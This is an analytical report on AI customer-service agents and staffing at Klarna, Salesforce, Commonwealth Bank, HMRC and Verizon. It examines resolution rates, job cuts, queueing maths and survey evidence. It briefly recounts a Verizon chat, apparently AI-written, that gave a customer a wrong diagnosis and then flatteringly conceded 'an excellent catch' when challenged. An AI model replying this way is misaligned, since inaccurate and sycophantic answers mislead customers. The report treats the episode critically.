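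There is little outside evidence of how well Klarna's AI agent works. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it in 2024, found that it repeated the help pages accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained that it gave generic answers and struggled with more complicated questions. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" but did not say how many customers had complained.

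In May 2025 Klarna's spokeswoman answered such criticism by saying that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and repeat contacts had fallen by 25%. Both figures match the press release of February 2024, which reported a fall from 11 minutes to two, or 82%, and the same 25% drop in repeat contacts. Klarna may have measured both again and got the same results, but more likely it was repeating the figures from the first month. A month is also a short time in which to see whether customers contact support again.

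### Klarna's savings and staffing in 2026

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. CX Dive's report doesn't make clear whether that was one year's saving or the total since the launch. If it was the total, Klarna saved about $34 million a year over those 21 months, less than the $40 million it first forecast.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs have risen in the meantime, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 they were $58 million, up from $51 million a year before (Klarna, 2026). A firm can save money against its budget while its costs rise, if the budget allowed for a larger increase.

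Klarna's customer base also grew, from about 86 million active customers in the third quarter of 2024 to 120 million in mid-2026, so its quarterly spending per customer fell only from about 49 cents to 48 cents. Each customer now uses Klarna more, which should produce more questions, and revenue has grown faster than the service bill. Still, one might expect a steeper fall in cost per customer from the announcements. Both quarters came after the launch, so the comparison misses any saving in the first months, and the "operations" part of the spending covers more than customer service.

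Klarna's results for mid-2026 contain no figures on the AI agent. In the most recent public estimate, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, Klarna said the agent did the work of 800 full-time workers. Siemiatkowski expects the company to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody, it would fall below 2,000 in two years (3,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,920), so the plan leaves room for a good deal of hiring.

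Klarna has kept its flexible workforce. In early 2026 Siemiatkowski said that the company was recruiting support workers from among its own customers, who log on for a while to earn extra money, like Uber drivers. The AI agent answers the easy questions, and he described human help as a "VIP experience", CX Dive reported. He also wants Klarna to offer a person to everyone who asks for one, so it is unclear how that help would be exclusive. He hopes to rely less on the contractors in the long run.

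Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction with the new workers is "through the roof", but he didn't give a score or say how many workers there are. The workers like Klarna enough to work for it, and he didn't say whether they handle the same mix of problems as the contractors' staff. Even a high score therefore wouldn't show that the arrangement would work for millions of chats.

### Salesforce's larger claim

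Salesforce's support staff help companies use its software for managing sales and customer records, which is closer to technical support than to handling a shop's refunds. The team receives about two million requests a year, or roughly one per working day for each of the 9,000 people it once had. By comparison, a Taobao worker handles more than 40 chats a day.

In late summer 2025, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had reduced the support team "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" because AI agents meant he needed fewer people. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* also reports his claim that the AI agent and the support workers had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, and that their satisfaction scores were "about the same".

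The AI agent, Agentforce, had been answering questions on Salesforce's help site since October 2024. The company started with logged-in, English-speaking customers and 10% of the site's traffic, and has often reported its results.

| Published | Conversations | Resolved | Passed to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 380,000 | 84% | 2% |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 84% | about 5% |
| Around autumn 2025 | 1.7 million | 76% | 5% |
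| April 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% | not given |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% | not given |
| After June 2026 | over 5 million | over 63% | not given |

The first row comes from Salesforce (2025), the company's results for its 2025 financial year. The last row comes from Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution*, a page for prospective buyers. The page is undated, but its higher count of conversations means it dates from after June 2026.

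### Why the rate fell from 84% to 63%

The figures can't all be running totals, though they look like it. If they were, the AI agent would have resolved 38% of the new conversations it handled between autumn 2025 and April 2026, then 81% of the next batch, then 20%. Its performance is unlikely to have swung that much. Salesforce must have reported on different periods, counted in different ways, or updated the number of conversations on a page without updating the percentage.

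Salesforce's figures are also inconsistent. The company counts a conversation as resolved if it ends without a handover to a person. The resolved and transferred shares should therefore add up to 100%, but in February 2025 they came to 86%. Parker Harris, Salesforce's technology chief, said that the 15% not resolved went to people, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce*. That is about seven times the official transfer rate of 2%. Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary, gave resolution rates of both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" for the same AI agent in one passage.

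Some of the fall is probably real, because the AI agent took on harder and more varied questions as Salesforce opened it to everyone. The Japanese version is the clearest example. Salesforce said this version had resolved 86% of its first 12,000 conversations, but Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We're Just Getting Started* gives an overall rate of 77% by the time it passed 50,000. The rate for the later conversations alone must have been about 74%.

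Salesforce also made it easier to reach a person. At first the AI agent passed only 1% of conversations to staff, which managers celebrated until they read the chats. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that customers had been asking for a person while the AI agent kept trying to help. Salesforce let the share rise to about 5%, and managers said that satisfaction improved. The resolution rate, as the company defined it, had been highest when the service was frustrating customers most. But this change accounts for only three or four points of the fall in that rate.

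A change in how Salesforce counts conversations may explain more. The company now tracks customers who ask for a person at the start, and it notes that some use the AI agent only to open a support case. If Salesforce once left these conversations out and later counted them as handovers, the resolution rate would drop without any change in the service. Leaving them out again would raise it. For example, if they made up a tenth of all conversations, the rate would rise from 63% to 70%. Salesforce has not explained the changes, so this is only a guess.

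Salesforce also tests its AI agent internally with several hundred invented questions, and a second AI system checks whether the agent's first answer to each is relevant, correct and complete. In October 2025, 60% of answers passed, according to Stauber, a senior director at the company. The published resolution rate around that time was 76%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test is deliberately strict and the agent can correct itself later in a real conversation. Still, some customers whose problems counted as resolved had probably received an incomplete or wrong answer. The share of passing answers later rose to 76%, while the published resolution rate fell.

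### What happened to the 4,000 workers

Salesforce's AI agent seems to have taken much less work from support staff than its number of conversations suggests. Salesforce said that by spring 2025 the agent had handled 750,000 requests, and cases reaching the support team were down 7% on the year before. VentureBeat reported a 5% fall by mid-2025, after a million conversations. The support team gets about 1.5 million requests in nine months, so a 5% fall is about 75,000 cases, or one for every 11 of the roughly 840,000 conversations the agent was said to have resolved. If each of those conversations had replaced a case, the number of cases would have fallen by more than half.

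The other ten were probably questions that customers would otherwise have answered for themselves or left unanswered. One customer told Salesforce that she used to read four or five posts on its community page to find an answer, so the AI agent saved her time rather than a support worker's. Demand from a growing customer base may also have hidden part of the effect, though the help site's traffic rose by only 2%.

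Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had redeployed 500 support engineers, 5.6% of 9,000, which roughly matches the 5% fall in cases by then. A few months later, Benioff's figure was 4,000. Unless cases dropped sharply in between, each remaining worker would have had to handle about 70% more of them. AI may have made that possible, since Salesforce uses it to summarise a problem before a worker takes over. Salesforce hasn't said whether customers waited longer.

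Salesforce has also not published a breakdown of the 4,000. In April 2026 it wrote that it had redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers into growing parts of the business and had managed the rest by not filling other vacancies. Some moved into contract renewals or into advising customers on how to set up the software, and the company profiled several who were happy with the move. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 posts disappeared in some other way. Ordinary departures could account for many of these, but people would have to leave quickly to shrink a team by that much in a year.

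Benioff was more cautious with investors than on the podcast. On an earnings call in 2025, he said of the AI agent, "There's also a lot that cannot be resolved," and added that those problems had to go to people, HR Dive reported. By 2026 the AI agent was handling twice as many inquiries as the support workers, according to CXM's *Salesforce's AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*. But the support team still receives about two million requests a year.

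### Equal satisfaction and the reasons to claim it

Klarna and Salesforce both say that customers are as satisfied with AI as with people. Neither company assigned customers at random, so, as at Nubank, support workers mostly see the customers the AI agent couldn't help. Those workers could easily be better at the job than the AI agent and still get the same average score. In Taobao's randomized comparison of similar chats, customers rated the AI agent 0.41 points out of five lower than human workers.

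Salesforce has an interest in a good result because it sells Agentforce to other companies and uses its own help site to advertise it. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, reported that Agentforce sales had reached $1.2 billion a year by mid-2026. In June 2026 Salesforce launched a ready-made version that costs $2 per resolution, and cited the 70% rate as proof that it works. Salesforce also agreed to buy Fin, whose "assumed resolutions" raise similar questions.

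Under the new pricing, a buyer pays nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback. That gives Salesforce a reason to make the product work, but the buyer would apparently still pay $2 if the customer closed the window without doing either.

Klarna doesn't sell its AI agent, but it made its largest claims about AI while preparing for its stock market listing in September 2025. Investors had valued the company at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion a year later. Leggett wondered how much of the saving was presentation for investors. Klarna admitted to lower quality four months before the listing, however, which is some evidence that not all its statements were salesmanship.

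### The missing figures

Only Klarna has given a figure for repeat contacts, which it says fell by 25%. It hasn't stated a time window or split the figure by type of problem. A large fall in repeat questions about whether a payment went through could hide a rise in repeat contacts about disputed debts. Carter makes a similar criticism of Salesforce. She wants to see how often customers return with the same problem, separately for password resets and billing disputes.

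Neither company has reported how many customers gave up. Salesforce does count "abandons", but only people who leave before asking a question. Someone who asks, gets a useless answer and leaves counts as resolved. Neither has published independently audited satisfaction scores or survey response rates. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's key test was whether the AI agent made fewer and less serious mistakes than people. Klarna hasn't published those error rates, which would be the most direct evidence for its claim.

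## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: job cuts made on a forecast of fewer calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Support workers could check this claim from their own work, whereas few outsiders could check Klarna's and Salesforce's counts of what their AI agents did. The workers said calls were rising, and their union took the bank to a tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs.

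### The cut and the reversal

Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, reported that the bank used a voice bot, software that talks to callers on the phone, to triage incoming calls. This presumably meant asking callers what they wanted and sending them to the right place. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) put the planned cuts at 90 jobs, 45 of them in direct banking. The bank reversed the 45 direct banking cuts.

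The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, disputed the bank's reason for the cuts. In *WIN*, a notice to members, the union says members had reported that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It also says the bank refused to be open about its call numbers, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

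The bank backed down around 21 August, a few days before the next hearing. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". Under Australian law, a redundancy is generally genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between staying in their jobs, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

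### What the bank conceded

The bank publicly conceded that it had poorly assessed how many workers it needed, but its statement didn't mention calls. Two secondhand accounts of reporting by the Australian Financial Review describe fuller concessions. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank conceded that workloads had increased. According to Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, it conceded that calls had risen. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months.

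The union also called the bank's claim of falling calls "an outright lie", and its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, described AI as a cover for cutting costs. The bank conceded neither allegation. An honest mistake would also explain the facts, since managers who saw calls rise in the winter may have expected the rise to be temporary and the bot's savings to last.

The bank's figure of 2,000 calls could be correct. A bot can keep 2,000 calls a week away from workers while total calls grow by more than that for unrelated reasons. The bank needed to forecast how many calls would still reach its workers and how long each would take.

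Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that is too few to account for 45 jobs. Full-time workers in Australia usually work 38 hours a week, so 45 of them are paid for 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each call saved. If they spend only 60% of their paid time on calls, and the rest on breaks, training, leave and waiting for calls, that is still 31 minutes a call. If calls took six minutes, the bot would have saved about nine jobs on the same 60% assumption. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had asked the first questions, and some of the jobs may have been part-time.

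Neither the bank's statement nor the union's includes a waiting time, a customer rating or a repeat-contact rate. The bank also reversed its decision before the cut had taken full effect. If the union is right about the overtime, the bank was short-staffed before it had lost the 45 workers, who made up under 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

The bank has since moved to extend an AI agent, which connects customers with support, beyond its retail bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced a two-day parliamentary inquiry in November 2026 into thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring.

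### Why a small forecasting error makes a long queue

Call centres usually work out how many people they need with the Erlang C formula, which starts from the amount of work that arrives. If 200 people call in an hour and each call takes six minutes, that is 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of work. Twenty workers could keep up only if each call arrived just as another ended. Real calls come in bunches, so the centre needs some workers free to take them.

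Let A be the hours of work that arrive each hour, N the number of workers and T the average length of a call. Then:

P(wait) = X / (X + S)

X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = the sum of A^k / k! for every k from 0 to N − 1

average wait = P(wait) × T / (N − A)

P(wait) is the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. N − A is the spare capacity, and the average wait grows very quickly as spare capacity approaches zero. With 25 workers, the spare capacity is five and the chance of waiting is 21%, so the average wait is 0.21 × 6 / 5 minutes, or about 15 seconds. With 21 workers, the spare capacity is one and the chance of waiting is 76%, so the average wait is 0.76 × 6 / 1 minutes, or about 4.6 minutes. Cutting 16% of the workers makes the average wait 18 times as long.

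The table shows what happens if a manager starts with 25 workers, expects AI to take some of the calls, and cuts the team.

| Calls an hour | Minutes per call | Hours of work | Workers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 20 | 25 | 15 seconds |
| 200 | 6 | 20 | 22 | 1.7 minutes |
| 200 | 6 | 20 | 21 | 4.6 minutes |
| 180 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 48 seconds |
| 180 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 21 | 2.8 minutes |
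| 180 | 7 | 21 | 21 | grows until callers give up |
| 210 | 6 | 21 | 21 | grows until callers give up |

If AI takes 10% of the calls and the rest stay the same, callers wait 48 seconds on average with 21 workers, which is tolerable but three times the original wait. Keeping the wait at about 15 seconds would take 23 workers, so a 10% fall in calls justifies cutting only two of the 25 jobs.

AI usually takes the quickest calls, which raises the average length of the rest. If the 20 calls it takes each hour would have lasted only a minute and a half, the remaining 180 average 6.5 minutes, and callers wait nearly three minutes. Removing quick calls alone can't raise the average above 6.7 minutes, because the remaining calls can't total more than the original 1,200 minutes. The average can reach seven minutes only if the remaining calls themselves get longer, perhaps because customers have to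 repeat what they told the AI or are annoyed that it failed. Those calls would take up all of the 21 workers' time, and the queue would never clear.

The last row resembles Commonwealth Bank's mistake. The manager expected fewer calls and got 5% more, which is enough to overwhelm the smaller team.

Large call centres are more efficient, but they have less spare capacity to absorb a rise in calls. Suppose a centre takes 2,000 calls an hour, ten times as many. It needs only 210 workers, not 250, to answer in about 14 seconds, because random variations in demand partly cancel out when there are many callers. If it cuts four workers, about the 2% that Commonwealth Bank planned, the wait rises to 34 seconds. A 3% rise in calls would then use up all its capacity.

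Erlang C assumes that callers arrive at a steady average rate and never hang up. In practice, some callers give up, which limits the queue, and some of those call again later, which lengthens it. Managers can also respond to a growing queue by offering overtime or putting team leaders on the phones, as the union says Commonwealth Bank did. A bad forecast may therefore raise overtime costs before it affects customer ratings.

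### HMRC: fewer calls, but longer ones

The best-documented case of what happens when a service plans for fewer calls over several years is HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. HMRC expected taxpayers to move online and planned to need fewer support workers as they did. Taxpayers can't switch to a competitor, and HMRC's digital services were mostly ordinary web pages and an app, not AI agents. But HMRC faced the same forecasting problem, and independent auditors have examined its figures.

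The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that HMRC agreed in 2021 to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024–25, and that the government later raised the target to £149 million. In 2022–23 people used HMRC's online accounts and app 199 million times, up from 62 million in 2016–17, but they also made 38 million phone calls, and advisers answered only about 53% of them.

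HMRC's frontline staff fell by 9% between 2019–20 and 2023–24, from about 20,000 to 18,200. Most of the fall was in a department whose work was moving elsewhere in government, and the largest group, which deals with personal tax, shrank by only 4%. Yet the average wait to speak to someone rose from five minutes in 2018–19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023–24. In 2022–23 customers spent 7.0 million hours on hold, while support workers spent 4.7 million hours handling their calls. Staff cuts don't explain all of this. The number of income taxpayers grew by 10% in three years because tax thresholds hardly moved while pay rose, and HMRC's staff took a third more sick leave.

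HMRC's calls also changed as the queueing example assumes. Workers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but the average call took 21% longer, at 13 minutes 48 seconds instead of 11 minutes 24 seconds, so the time they spent on calls fell by only 6%. The auditors suggest that simple questions had moved online, that workers had become less efficient, or that callers who finally got through raised several problems at once. HMRC didn't know how much each mattered. From April to July 2026, the average call took 16 minutes 51 seconds, 48% longer than in 2019–20 (HMRC, 2026).

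Poor service also created more calls. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 were "failure demand", up from 65% five years earlier. These are calls made because something has gone wrong, and they include calls about HMRC's own mistakes and delays, calls to check on progress, and some that result from customers' errors. A taxpayer who has waited months for a reply to a letter phones to ask about it, and the worker who takes the call has less time to answer letters. The auditors called this a "declining spiral of service pressures and cuts".

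HMRC's chatbot shows the gap between containment and resolution. In 2022–23, 66% of customers who used it did not ask for a person, but when auditors tested it with 53 questions, it fully resolved 51%. The auditors' questions were illustrative, not a sample of what taxpayers ask, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The chatbot dates from 2020 and mostly points people to guidance, so a current AI agent would probably do much better.

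In 2023 HMRC began to force customers to move online. For three months it closed the helpline for people who file their own tax returns, giving two working days' notice. The closure released 350 workers for other tasks. HMRC judged it a success because people still filed and paid. But HMRC hadn't measured the effect on customers who couldn't get help, and charities that advise taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own lines. In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the line for half of every year, but dropped the plan within a day because of criticism.

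HMRC had also expected the closures to improve its published results, which measure the share of callers who reach a worker. Closing a line reduces the number of people who try and fail to get through. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later wrote that it was concerned HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service to drive taxpayers to digital channels". According to Civil Service World, HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the committee's claims "completely baseless". Like the firms in Dukes and Zhu's model, HMRC could save money by raising hassle costs, but callers would have much the same experience if its lines were overloaded unintentionally.

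### What followed the audit

At the start of 2024–25 HMRC planned to cut its frontline workforce by a further 14% in one year to stay within its budget. It had estimated that January that it would be about 950 people, or 6%, short of what it needed to meet its targets even if every planned improvement worked. Many of those improvements were at an early stage. The auditors judged the approach "too aggressive" and advised HMRC to let new digital services settle in, measure the savings, and only then cut staff.

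*HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines* (Williams, 2024) reports that the Treasury announced £51 million for the helplines within hours of the audit's publication in May 2024. The table shows what happened to the phone service. The first row comes from the auditors, the next two from ICAEW, the professional body for accountants, and the rest from HMRC.

| Period | Attempts to reach a worker that succeeded | Average wait |
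|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 71.1% | 16 minutes |
| 2023–24 | 66.4% | 23 minutes |
| 2024–25 | 71.5% | 19 minutes |
| 2025–26 | 85.1% | 13 minutes |
| April–July 2026 | 88.4% | 11 minutes |

In 2025–26 HMRC met its target of 85% for the first time since 2017–18. HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) credits better digital services and guidance, and extra funding for more support workers, but doesn't separate the two effects. The share of contacts that were digital or automated rose only from 76.2% to 78.0% that year, which suggests that the extra workers account for much of the improvement. But calls have also fallen. HMRC received 9.4 million in the four months to July 2026, a rate of about 28 million a year, although those months miss the January rush before the tax deadline.

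Even after this recovery, callers wait about twice as long as in 2018–19. HMRC estimated that around two thirds of the calls its workers handled in 2025–26 could have been resolved online, almost exactly the share it had estimated for all calls two years earlier. Callers may not know about the online services, may not trust them, or may have tried them and failed. If HMRC had cut staff because it expected these "avoidable" calls to disappear soon, it would have been wrong for at least two years.

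HMRC's overall satisfaction score, which combines phone, webchat and digital services, fell only from 82.0% in 2021–22 to 78.7% in the first 11 months of 2023–24. Over the same period, satisfaction with the phone service dropped from 65% to 43.5%. The overall score presumably fell less because most of the people surveyed had used digital services, which they liked. A consumer firm that reports one satisfaction score for its whole service after introducing an AI agent could miss a similar decline.

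### How common cuts and reversals are

Most customer service departments haven't cut staff because of AI. In a Gartner survey of 275 heads of customer service and support, 21% said they had (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). Those departments cut 16.7% of their workers on average over 18 months. If all the departments are the same size and the others cut nobody because of AI, that is about 3.5% of support jobs across the group. The 16.7% cut is close to the loss of four workers out of 25 in the queueing example, so its effect on waiting times would depend heavily on how much work the AI took over.

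The share of customer service departments cutting jobs has barely changed in a year, although AI agents have improved a great deal. In an October 2025 survey of 321 service leaders (Gartner, 2025), 20% reported cuts and 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers.

Many firms reduce support staff without announcing layoffs. In the November 2026 results, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving support workers elsewhere in the business, while 20% were using forced reductions. Gartner (2026), which draws on the 2025 survey, found that 63% were reducing frontline numbers gradually as people left, and that 31% had made or planned layoffs by early 2027. A hiring freeze, unlike a round of layoffs, gives a union no announcement to challenge.

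Reversals are harder to count. In the latest survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. In February, Gartner (2026) had forecast that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for their cuts would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. Its analysts see the survey figures as early support for this forecast.

These figures don't show whether the forecast will turn out to be right. About 19 departments (7%) have rehired, and about 58 (21%) cut staff because of AI. If all those that rehired had cut because of AI, about a third of the departments that made such cuts have reversed them at least partly so far. Including those that plan to rehire could raise the share above four fifths. However, "previous reductions" may include cuts unrelated to AI, and a department that rehired two people counts the same as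 one that rehired 200. Klarna would probably count as having rehired, though its return to hiring began with two freelancers.

Gartner surveyed managers but not workers or customers. Managers have reasons to describe their own decisions favourably, and Gartner sells them advice on those decisions. Managers may also leave out contractors' employees, who made up all of Klarna's first reduction.

Some employers apparently cut jobs before AI has saved them any work. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, told CX Dive that most layoffs in 2025 had nothing to do with AI, and that when AI was a factor, companies were usually cutting staff to free up money to invest in it. A company that does this is counting on calls to fall, and until they do, its remaining workers have to handle the existing calls.

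Other surveys suggest that reversal is more common. The Washington Times (2026) cites one by Careerminds, a workforce services firm, in which about a third of companies that made AI layoffs had rehired for 25% to 50% of the jobs, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. It also cites Forrester's estimate that 55% of employers regretted AI layoffs. These figures cover all kinds of jobs, and Careerminds sells services to restructuring companies. The newspaper found no reliable national count of workers who lost jobs to chatbots and got them back.

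Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are not much better evidence. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, about 4.5% of the total. Some employers may use AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting, as the Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of doing, while others may avoid mentioning AI. The count also excludes hiring freezes.

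### Employment and downsizing research

Payroll records can show changes in employment without relying on the reasons companies give for them. The US data described earlier suggest that firms are hiring fewer beginners in customer service. In an older Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, to official employment records. They found no measurable effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. However, their data end in 2024, before many firms let AI agents handle customers on their own, and Danish firms may have used AI differently from American ones.

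In the 2015 article *Customer reactions to downsizing*, Johannes Habel and Martin Klarmann found that customer satisfaction tended to fall after large companies reduced their workforce. It is hard to say how much of this the cuts caused, because companies often cut staff when they are already in trouble, and their customers may have been unhappy for the same reasons. The cuts also covered whole companies, including factory and office jobs that customers never see. Customers notice sooner when a company cuts the people who answer its phones, and research from before language models did not test whether an AI agent can make up for the lost staff.

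## Verizon and Uber: staff cuts alongside new AI systems in 2026

Verizon, the largest mobile carrier in the United States, seems to be a useful but imperfect test of whether AI can make up for lost support staff. It made its largest single round of layoffs in late 2025 and began replacing some support workers with AI agents a few months later. It also has two similar rivals, AT&T and T-Mobile, whose customers answer the same satisfaction surveys. But Verizon hasn't said how many support workers it cut, and it changed its prices and offers in the same year.

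### Which jobs Verizon cut

Dan Schulman became Verizon's chief executive in October 2025. On 20 November he told staff in *Building a stronger Verizon* (2025) that the company would cut more than 13,000 jobs "across the organization" and spend much less on outsourced labour. Reuters' *Verizon cutting more than 13,000 jobs as it restructures* (2025) reported that more than 80% of those losing their jobs would leave in December.

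Verizon cut about 20% of what it calls its management workforce, which is not unionized, a spokesperson said in a report carried by Newsday. About 70,000 of Verizon's roughly 100,000 US employees were not in a union at the end of 2024, so this group must include many people who don't manage anyone. Some may have answered customers' calls, but Verizon gave no breakdown by job.

The cut in outsourced labour may have affected customer service more, as it did at Klarna. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 Schulman credited AI with lowering "vendor support costs" by up to 70%. The phrase could refer to outside call centres or to contractors who maintain software, and the 70% reduction may apply to only one contract.

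Verizon followed with two smaller rounds of cuts. In May it cut several hundred jobs, mostly in its smaller business units. In July it announced the sale of 274 shops to franchise owners and about 500 corporate job cuts, which together affected about 3,000 people. The Next Web's headline, *Verizon cuts 3,000 retail jobs as AI replaces customer service* (2026), linked the cuts to AI, but most of these people worked in shops that still need staff. When Verizon sold shops the previous November, about seven in ten of their workers took jobs with the new owners, according to Tolomia's *Verizon is selling 274 stores and slashing about 3,000 jobs* (2026).

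Verizon said that AI had not caused the November or May cuts, and the timing gives this some support. In early June, Schulman said Verizon had spent three months experimenting with AI agents that were "replacing some of our customer service reps", so the experiment began around March, after most of the 13,000 had gone. Verizon could still have cut jobs because it expected AI to take over the work later.

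### What AI does in Verizon's calls and chats

Schulman wants AI agents to handle routine questions, such as a forgotten password or the amount of a bill, and support workers to deal with harder problems together with an AI system. He expects AI to displace "a large percentage" of customer service work, according to *Verizon CEO* (Willing, 2026). Max Ball, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that many of the remaining jobs "will be brutally hard", because only complex and sensitive problems will reach people.

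Schulman also said that the AI agents' customer satisfaction rate was 1,280 basis points, or 12.8 percentage points, better than "what we had before". He didn't say whether "before" meant support workers, an older chatbot or both, or whether the customers had asked similar questions. The Next Web later went further than his remark, describing the score as nearly 13% higher than that of human workers on comparable contacts.

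An AI agent could show a gain of this size just by handling easier questions. Suppose half of all contacts are easy and half are hard, and workers satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, for an average of 75%. If an AI agent takes all the easy contacts and satisfies 87.8% of those customers, it scores 12.8 points above the workers' old average, even though it does slightly worse than they did on the same questions.

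When a Verizon customer calls to complain about a high bill, AI can also help choose the offer most likely to persuade them to stay, according to Umoh (2026) in *Verizon cut a 10-day process to 2 hours*. The anger-detecting software that Dukes and Zhu described had a similar purpose.

Verizon is also changing how it judges service. For years it prioritized containment, which could reward employees for ending a contact without solving the problem. Alfonso Villanueva, who runs its consumer business, now puts customer satisfaction ahead of cost. He gives the example of a customer with poor reception at home, who might once have been offered a discount or a new phone. A femtocell, a small device that improves indoor coverage, would have fixed the problem for about a fifth of the phone's cost.

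### Jobs returning to the United States

Schulman expects to bring some jobs back to the US even as AI automates much of the work, according to Fortune's *CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer service* (2026). AT&T has been more specific, promising that US-based employees will serve its home internet, home phone and postpaid mobile customers (those who pay a monthly bill) by the end of 2027, according to Keith's *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027* (2026). Many of the jobs will be full-time and unionised, and AT&T will rely less on contractors.

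Carriers are under political pressure to move call-centre jobs back to the US. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, voted to consider measures that would encourage this (FCC, 2026).

Automation also makes it cheaper to bring customer service back to the US. Suppose a contact costs $6 with an offshore worker, as in the earlier worked example, and $13.50 with an American one. Offshore workers would handle 100 contacts for $600. If an AI agent takes all 100 first, at $1 each, and American workers handle the 37 it can't finish, the total is also about $600. The firm could say it had brought its customer service home while employing far fewer people.

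### A complaint about live chat

In June 2026 the technology site Wccftech reported that poor AI replies in Verizon's live chat were angering customers. The article, Sohail's *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (2026), relies on one Reddit discussion. A customer told Verizon that her service was terrible at home but fine two blocks away. The reply gave an old address on her account as the cause. She pointed out that a visiting service worker couldn't get a connection on her block either. The next message called this "an excellent catch" and agreed that her address could not affect someone else's device.

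Sohail attributed the messages to a chatbot, but the customer called the sender a "rep". A support worker may have pasted in an AI-suggested reply. Either way, Verizon gave her a wrong diagnosis and dropped it as soon as she objected. Her problem also sounds like the one Villanueva would solve with a femtocell.

The discussion can't show how common such replies are, because people rarely post about a chat that correctly told them their bill. A service that handled 99% of its chats well would still produce 10,000 bad ones in every million, which could lead to many complaints. Not everyone in the discussion blamed AI. A former employee complained instead about offshore call centres, saying Verizon used to advertise that it didn't use them.

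### Lower churn and more subscribers

Schulman calls churn "the clearest measure" of whether Verizon's changes are working (Estrada, 2026, *The metrics driving Verizon’s turnaround*). In the first quarter of 2026, Verizon lost 0.90% of its consumer postpaid phone lines each month, down from 0.95% in the previous quarter, and churn was below 0.85% in March. At 0.90% a month, Verizon would lose about 10% of these lines a year.

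The improvement looks smaller when measured from the third quarter of 2025, the last full quarter before Verizon announced the cuts. The rate that quarter was 0.91% (Verizon, 2025), almost the same as in the first full quarter after most of the staff had left.

Subscriber numbers improved much more. In the first quarter of 2026, Verizon gained a net 55,000 postpaid phone lines, the first time since 2013 that it had gained lines in that quarter. The gain came from business customers. The consumer side lost 35,000 lines, compared with 356,000 a year earlier. In the third quarter Verizon gained 406,000 lines, up from 44,000 a year before, according to *Inside Dan Schulman's war on the old Verizon* (Umoh, 2026). It also added 137,000 customer accounts, its best quarterly result in more than a decade.

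These figures make a collapse in service unlikely, but better prices could explain them. Schulman had blamed the loss of about 2.25 million customers over three years mainly on price rises and competition, according to Miami Herald's *Verizon CEO sends blunt warning on future of jobs after layoffs* (2026). Morningstar analyst Michael Hodel said in April that lower pricing had helped Verizon attract customers. In June the company dropped its activation and upgrade fees and started a rewards programme. Villanueva also wanted to let customers unhappy with their bills add home internet for $10 or $15 a month, which could save a household up to $60. Customers who buy two services from one company find it harder to leave.

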